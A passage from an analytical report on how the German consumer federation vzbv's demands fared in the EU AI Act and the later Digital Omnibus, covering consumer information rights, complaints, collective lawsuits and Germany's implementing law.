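vzbv's own example of discrimination in housing was a case the US government brought against Facebook over targeted housing advertisements. Annex III does cover software that targets job advertisements, but it has no equivalent for flats.

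### The requests of 2023

The negotiators adopted the Council's wording on insurance, which vzbv had backed. Parliament wanted to cover systems that influence eligibility for life or health insurance, while the Council wanted to cover risk assessment and pricing. The Council's version is more useful to consumers, because an insurer can exclude people without refusing them by charging more than they can afford. By this time vzbv had stopped asking for car and household insurance to be covered, which neither institution had proposed.

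vzbv lost on fraud detection. Parliament had exempted it from the entry on credit scoring, vzbv wanted the exemption removed, and the final law contains it. vzbv's evidence was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly because of discriminatory software. This shows how much damage such software can do, but it involved a public authority and state benefits. A similar system today would more likely fall under the entry on public benefits, which has no exemption for fraud detection.

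The scope of the exemption is also unclear. Annex III refers to systems for "detecting financial fraud" in general, while Recital 58, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers only systems "provided for by Union law" for that purpose. A lender that builds its own fraud detector probably has a better case under the Annex than a consumer organisation would have under the recital, because the Annex is binding.

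vzbv also supported Parliament's plan to make the recommender systems of very large social media platforms high-risk. Its reason was the spread of false information and hate speech, which has little to do with the economic harm it had stressed in 2021. The final Annex III does not include these systems. The omission matters less than it might seem, since the EU's Digital Services Act already makes the largest platforms assess such risks and pay for a yearly independent audit.

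### Who does the checking

In 2021 vzbv wanted a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to do conformity assessments, to check every high-risk system before it came onto the market. It wanted another check whenever there was good reason to think a system no longer met the requirements, for instance because someone had changed it or put it to a new use. The Commission's draft let most providers of Annex III systems check their own systems.

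vzbv argued that technical standards cannot capture all the ways in which a system might discriminate. Someone has to interpret how the provider collected and cleaned the data, and a company examining its own product may miss subtle or indirect bias. Yet on the next page vzbv asked for "established standards" to be the basis of the assessment. An outside examiner who works from the same standards will be more impartial than the company, but will share many of its blind spots.

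Its other evidence was the misuse of the CE mark, which manufacturers have put on products that broke safety law, including dangerous phone chargers. Those cases show that a mark based on a company's word is unreliable. But a company willing to lie about meeting the rules may also lie to an examiner, so the cases are at least as good an argument for more inspections after the sale.

vzbv also cited a 2020 survey in which 85% of German consumers said that AI systems should come onto the market only after independent experts had tested their safety. Only 17% thought that providers' own checks were enough. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so a few people must have agreed with both statements. The TÜV association, which commissioned the survey, represents testing companies that would earn money from compulsory checks, and vzbv did not mention this interest. The result is still believable,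 since few people would object to an independent safety test if nobody told them what it cost. It is weak evidence for checking every high-risk system, because the question was about AI in general.

Independent examiners do not always catch problems either. TÜV Rheinland, one of those testing companies, had certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

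The final Article 43 follows the Commission's approach. Providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including credit scoring and insurance. In the eighth, biometrics, they need a notified body unless they have fully applied official standards, in which case they may do the check themselves. AI in products follows the procedure set by the relevant product law. Recital 125 justifies limiting outside checks "at least in an initial phase" on the grounds that existing certifiers have their experience in product safety. The Commission can later extend outside checks to the other seven areas without a new law, so vzbv's demand could still be partly met.

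vzbv's second demand was more original. It wanted civil society organisations to be able to request an audit by a notified body when they had reasonable grounds to suspect that a system was illegal or did serious harm. The provider would have to open its data and records, and the auditor would publish a report. This would have dealt with the weakness of standards, since the auditor could look at a system's actual effects on people. But vzbv did not say who would pay, or how to stop organisations from using audits simply to burden companies they disliked.

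The final law contains no such right. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an anti-discrimination agency, can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test if a system's documents are insufficient, but consumer organisations cannot. vzbv also left audits on request out of its 2023 recommendations, though in the introduction it still called in general terms for stronger independent assessment.

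### Foundation models

Rules based on intended use work badly for a foundation model because the same model can write poems or assess tenants, depending on what developers build with it. The Council proposed applying high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, unless the provider excluded those uses "in good faith" in its instructions. vzbv thought no provider could honestly rule them out.

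vzbv preferred Parliament's plan, which would have required the developers of all foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their data and meet standards for performance and security. vzbv argued that a company building a product on a biased model inherits the bias and often cannot remove it, so the duty should fall on the original developer. It also asked for rules ensuring that the outside experts Parliament wanted to involve had no ties to the industry.

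In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly over, Germany, France and Italy proposed much lighter rules for foundation models. In a joint paper reported by Reuters, they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. On this issue, vzbv's own government opposed what vzbv had asked for that summer.

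Under the December deal, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data (Article 53). Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose a "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack (Article 55). Models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations are presumed to pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate others.

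The result is closer to Parliament's plan than to the three governments' paper, but the duty to assess and reduce risks, which vzbv had wanted for all models, does not apply to most of them. Article 55 does not require outside experts either. vzbv had warned that a definition based on the amount of training data would miss future models that learn from less but better data. The final definition of a general-purpose model avoids this problem, but the computing threshold has a similar one, since a more efficient model may fall below it and be just as dangerous.

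The final Act kept part of the Council's exclusion clause. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, as vzbv had wanted. The original provider must help unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU changed the high-risk rules before they had taken effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to make the Act easier to apply. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It became the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which has been in force since 27 July.

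The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

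The Omnibus leaves Annex III unchanged, and providers still assess their own compliance for most of the uses listed there. For products, the Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only adds convenience or efficiency does not make a product high-risk. It also moves machinery largely out of the Act and into machinery safety law.

The filter in Article 6(3) works as before, but the public will learn less about how providers use it. The Commission had proposed that providers no longer register systems they exempt from high-risk status. Parliament and the Council kept the registration but shortened it. Providers must still state which of the four conditions they rely on, but the database will no longer include a summary of their reasons. Authorities can still demand the full assessment. Consumer organisations will have less information to check whether providers understate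 their risks, as vzbv predicted they would.

Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the high-risk rules excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that Brussels had only given itself more time. She is largely right about the requirements for Annex III systems, which are much the same as in 2024. But the delay has lasting effects for consumers, because the rules do not cover high-risk systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarifies that selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a credit-scoring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to banks for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended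 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

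## Consumers' rights to information, explanation, complaint and collective action

The Commission's 2021 draft gave people no rights against a company that used AI on them. Providers of high-risk systems had to document them for the authorities and explain them to the businesses that used them. For consumers, the draft required only labels on systems that talk to people, software that reads emotions or sorts people by biometric data, and deepfakes. vzbv thought the labels were good in principle but that companies could easily defeat their purpose by putting them where hardly anyone would notice. The draft also had no term for consumers, and vzbv took this as a sign that consumers had been overlooked throughout the draft.

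The final law does not define consumers either. It refers to "affected persons" without defining them, and gives them the right to complain to an authority and the right to get an explanation. vzbv's *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2025), which comments on a German draft law, calls this a small number of individual rights.

### The explanation vzbv wanted

In 2021 vzbv wanted people to be able to ask why a high-risk system had produced a particular result in their case. The answer would have to include:

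- the input data, in plain language and a machine-readable format, with their source and who first collected them
- the model's logic and the criteria it optimises for
- measures of accuracy, robustness and fairness
- the purpose for which the company uses the system

vzbv's reason was practical. Someone who does not know which data a company used cannot point out that they are wrong or out of date, and cannot tell whether the decision was discriminatory. vzbv did not think the GDPR filled this gap, because it understood the GDPR's general duty to inform as covering only how a system works in general terms. A bank could then send every rejected customer the same paragraph about credit scoring.

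According to vzbv, providing this information would cost providers almost nothing, as they had to produce much of it anyway for the conformity assessment. That is true of accuracy figures, which are the same for every customer. But explaining one person's result takes separate work each time, which can be difficult with a complex model.

vzbv also wanted providers to inform the general public about their systems' data, logic and accuracy, and found the planned EU database of high-risk systems too superficial for this. Under the 2024 text, the database includes a short description of each system's data and logic and, for most systems, the instructions for use, which must cover accuracy and known risks. This meets a good part of the request, but a company does not have to tell its customers the name of the system it used on them.

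### Notice and explanation in the final law

Parliament added several rights and duties to the draft in June 2023, and vzbv supported all of them in its July recommendations. One required deployers to tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system. vzbv argued that people who do not know about the system will never ask for an explanation.

This duty is now in Article 26(11) (Article 29(6a) in Parliament's version). It covers Annex III systems that make decisions about people or "assist in making" them, so a company cannot avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. Parliament also wanted the notice to state the system's purpose and mention the right to an explanation. The final law includes both only in recital 93, which is not binding, and does not specify when or how people must be notified. Some companies will probably try to comply by adding a line to their terms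 and conditions.

Article 86 (68c) gives people the right to an explanation from the deployer. Parliament's version covered the role of the AI system, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data. The final version covers the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", but no longer mentions input data.

Consumers have a right to an explanation only if a decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They do not have to prove the harm, but a customer who simply paid too much may struggle to name a fundamental right that was affected. Parliament's version would have helped such a customer because it also covered harm to "socio-economic well-being".

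The GDPR has since turned out to be more useful than vzbv expected in 2021. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled (case C-203/22) that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Dun & Bradstreet could, for example, tell her how different data would have changed the result, but sending her a formula would not be enough. If it claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it would have to show them to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide what she could see.

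| vzbv's 2021 list | GDPR | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and their source | Yes, through the right of access | Not mentioned |
| Logic of the model | Yes, as applied to the person's data, if the decision was automated | Only the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| What the system optimises for | Only as far as the logic requires it | Not mentioned |
| Accuracy and fairness | No express right | Not mentioned |
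| Purpose | Yes, the purpose of using the data | Partly, through the system's role |

The ruling applies to automated decisions, which under the GDPR means decisions without meaningful human involvement. The court had already broadened this category in its 2023 Schufa judgment, when it held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 86 also covers cases where a person really weighed the software's output, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A customer rejected by software alone can therefore demand a fuller explanation than one rejected by an employee on the software's advice. Courts could narrow the difference by reading "clear and meaningful" in Article 86 in light of the 2025 ruling.

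### Complaints and inactive authorities

vzbv expected a right to complain to give companies a strong incentive to obey the Act, especially its bans. Article 85 (68a) lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. The authority must take complaints "into account" and handle them under its own procedures. This is close to what the Council had proposed in 2022, and it does not oblige the authority to decide an individual case.

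Parliament had also wanted people to be able to take an authority to court if it did not deal with their complaint. vzbv supported this, pointing to weak enforcement of the GDPR, but the negotiators dropped the proposal. The GDPR already contained such a right, however, and its enforcement problems suggest that the right would not have solved much on its own, though it would have given persistent complainants some leverage.

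The negotiators also rejected a wider mandate for the authorities. Parliament's version of Article 65(1), now Article 79(1), would have let an authority investigate an AI system because it endangered "the protection of consumers". The final article covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In April 2024 vzbv tried to overcome this limit by arguing from recital 48 that consumer protection is a fundamental right. It wanted consumer organisations to contribute their expertise when authorities examine risky systems, since the equality and data protection bodies named in the Act do not specialise in consumer law. An authority can still act against any breach of the Act, whatever the harm, but it will find it hard to use Article 79 against a system that complies with the Act but overcharges people.

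### Impact assessments

Parliament wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. vzbv agreed and asked that companies consult consumer organisations and other civil society groups as well as public consumer protection agencies.

The final Article 27 (formerly 29a) applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Credit scoring and insurance pricing are the main consumer-market uses in Annex III, so consumers lost less from the narrowing than it might seem. But a private company that analyses callers' emotions on its hotline does not have to do an assessment, even though its system is high-risk.

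Deployers must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong and how people can complain. They must send the results to the authority but do not have to publish them. Consulting affected groups is voluntary, and Recital 96 only mentions that deployers "could" involve civil society organisations.

### Lawsuits by consumer organisations

vzbv got what it wanted on collective lawsuits. In 2021 it had asked lawmakers to add the AI Act to the list of laws in Annex I of the Representative Actions Directive, under which approved organisations can sue on behalf of consumers. Parliament took this up and the final Article 110 does it.

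In 2023 vzbv argued that individuals often cannot sue a company because court cases are expensive, slow and complicated. A consumer organisation can spot a problem that recurs across many complaints and act before more people are harmed. According to vzbv, companies settled more than half of its legal actions out of court by promising to stop the practice, which also saves the authorities work.

vzbv's best-known success was against Volkswagen, which agreed in 2020 to pay German consumers €830 million in a settlement over manipulated diesel engines. The case shows that vzbv can sue a very large company and obtain money for people who would never have sued alone. It is a weaker argument for Article 110, because vzbv used an older German procedure that did not depend on the EU list, and the buyers all had cars with the same hidden software. People treated badly by an AI system may each have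 a different complaint, and many will not know they have one. The AI Act also contains no right to compensation, so vzbv would have to base a claim for money on other laws.

Article 110 is therefore most useful for stopping illegal practices, which vzbv promised in April 2024 to use it for. The article has applied since 27 July 2026, according to an unofficial copy of the amended Act, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. vzbv can already use it against breaches of the bans in Article 5.

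Since a directive binds governments, Germany also has to write the change into its own law. vzbv asked the Bundestag to add the AI Act to the list of consumer protection laws in the Injunctions Act (UKlaG), which lets vzbv sue companies to stop illegal practices. Germany's implementing law does not add it. This creates some doubt about whether vzbv can sue over breaches of the AI Act, but probably does not prevent it from doing so, because the list gives only examples.

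### Germany's implementing law

Germany should have named its authorities by 2 August 2025, but the Bundestag passed the necessary law only in June 2026. *Bundestag passes AI law* (heise online) reports that the governing parties voted for it, while the opposition and civil society criticised gaps in the protection of fundamental rights. The law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), took effect on 29 July.

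The law makes the Bundesnetzagentur the main authority and the central office for complaints. Its president, Klaus Müller, had called the Commission's draft too weak when he was head of vzbv. In a July statement (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), he called the finished Act "a milestone" and described the agency as "an enabler" for the AI industry as well as a protector of basic rights.

vzbv had asked for a single contact point since April 2024, so that consumers would not have to work out which authority was responsible. It got this, and it also won an argument over the wording. A ministry draft of September 2025 had required a complaints system that was easy to use, but the government's bill left only a reference to accessibility rules for people with disabilities. In a submission to the Bundestag, Blinn (2026), in *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!*, asked on vzbv's behalf for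 the old wording back. The final law contains it almost word for word. vzbv may well have helped to restore it, although the ministry wrote it.

vzbv's other main requests failed. It wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to remain the consumer's contact after passing a complaint to another authority, as it does under Germany's law on digital services. Otherwise, vzbv warned, people might start on a modern website and end up exchanging letters or faxes. Under the new law the agency forwards the complaint and tells the person who now has it. The law also orders the agency to inform companies about the Act, but does not include the matching duty towards consumers that vzbv had proposed.

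vzbv also wanted an independent advisory council that could bring new problems to the authorities without waiting for an invitation. In 2024 it asked for a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. By March 2026 its draft gave civil society eight of the sixteen seats, researchers four and business associations four. vzbv still called this balanced, though companies might not have agreed. It argued that consumers are often affected by AI but have less influence than business. The law contains no council. It requires only "appropriate, transparent and regular" involvement of civil society, unions, business and researchers, which, as Blinn objected, a single hearing each year could satisfy.

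Staffing may matter more than any of this. An early draft estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 129 posts for the AI Act, but the government's bill cut this to 43. vzbv pointed out that the agency had been allotted 99 for the law on digital services. The comparison is rough because other authorities share the AI work, but vzbv was right that the government had not explained why two-thirds of the posts were unnecessary.

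### A refused life insurance policy

Suppose a woman applies for life insurance in early 2028. The insurer's new software rates her as a high risk, and an employee studies the rating and turns her down.

Under the AI Act, an insurer that uses a high-risk system to make a decision about a customer must tell her so. If she asks, it must explain what part the system played and what the decision mainly rested on, such as an old diagnosis or her job. The software's maker does not have to answer her. Under the GDPR, she can also ask the insurer for her data and their source, which may show that the diagnosis belongs to another patient. If an employee simply approved whatever the software suggested, she can demand the fuller explanation that the Court of Justice described in 2025. But neither law clearly entitles her to know how often the software is wrong or whether it rates people like her unfairly.

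If the insurer accepts her but charges 5% more, it must still tell her about the software. But it could refuse a request under Article 86 to explain the price, on the grounds that such a small increase does not affect her significantly.

An insurance applicant can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which will pass her complaint to BaFin, the financial regulator responsible for insurers' AI. BaFin can check whether the insurer did its impact assessment and answered her request for an explanation, but the AI Act does not let it order the insurer to sell her a policy. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt text, the insurer can be fined up to €50,000 for withholding the explanation or skipping the assessment. Failing to tell her about the software carries a much higher maximum under the Act's own penalties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

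If the insurer routinely ignores such requests, vzbv could ask a court to order it to stop. That would help future applicants more than this woman. To win compensation, she would need a claim under another law, such as the ban on discrimination in private insurance. Even that ban lets insurers treat people differently by age or disability if recognised actuarial methods support it. If many customers had similar claims, vzbv could combine them in one lawsuit.

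A woman refused insurance today could do much less. Under the amended Article 113, the duties to give notice and assess the impact start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes insurance software high-risk also starts in December 2027. An insurer could therefore argue that it does not yet owe her an explanation, and would probably win.

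Even after that date, an insurer may escape these duties by keeping its old software unchanged, because the exemption for systems already on the market applies to "operators", including the companies that use them. The insurer's customers may then have to rely on the GDPR for an explanation.
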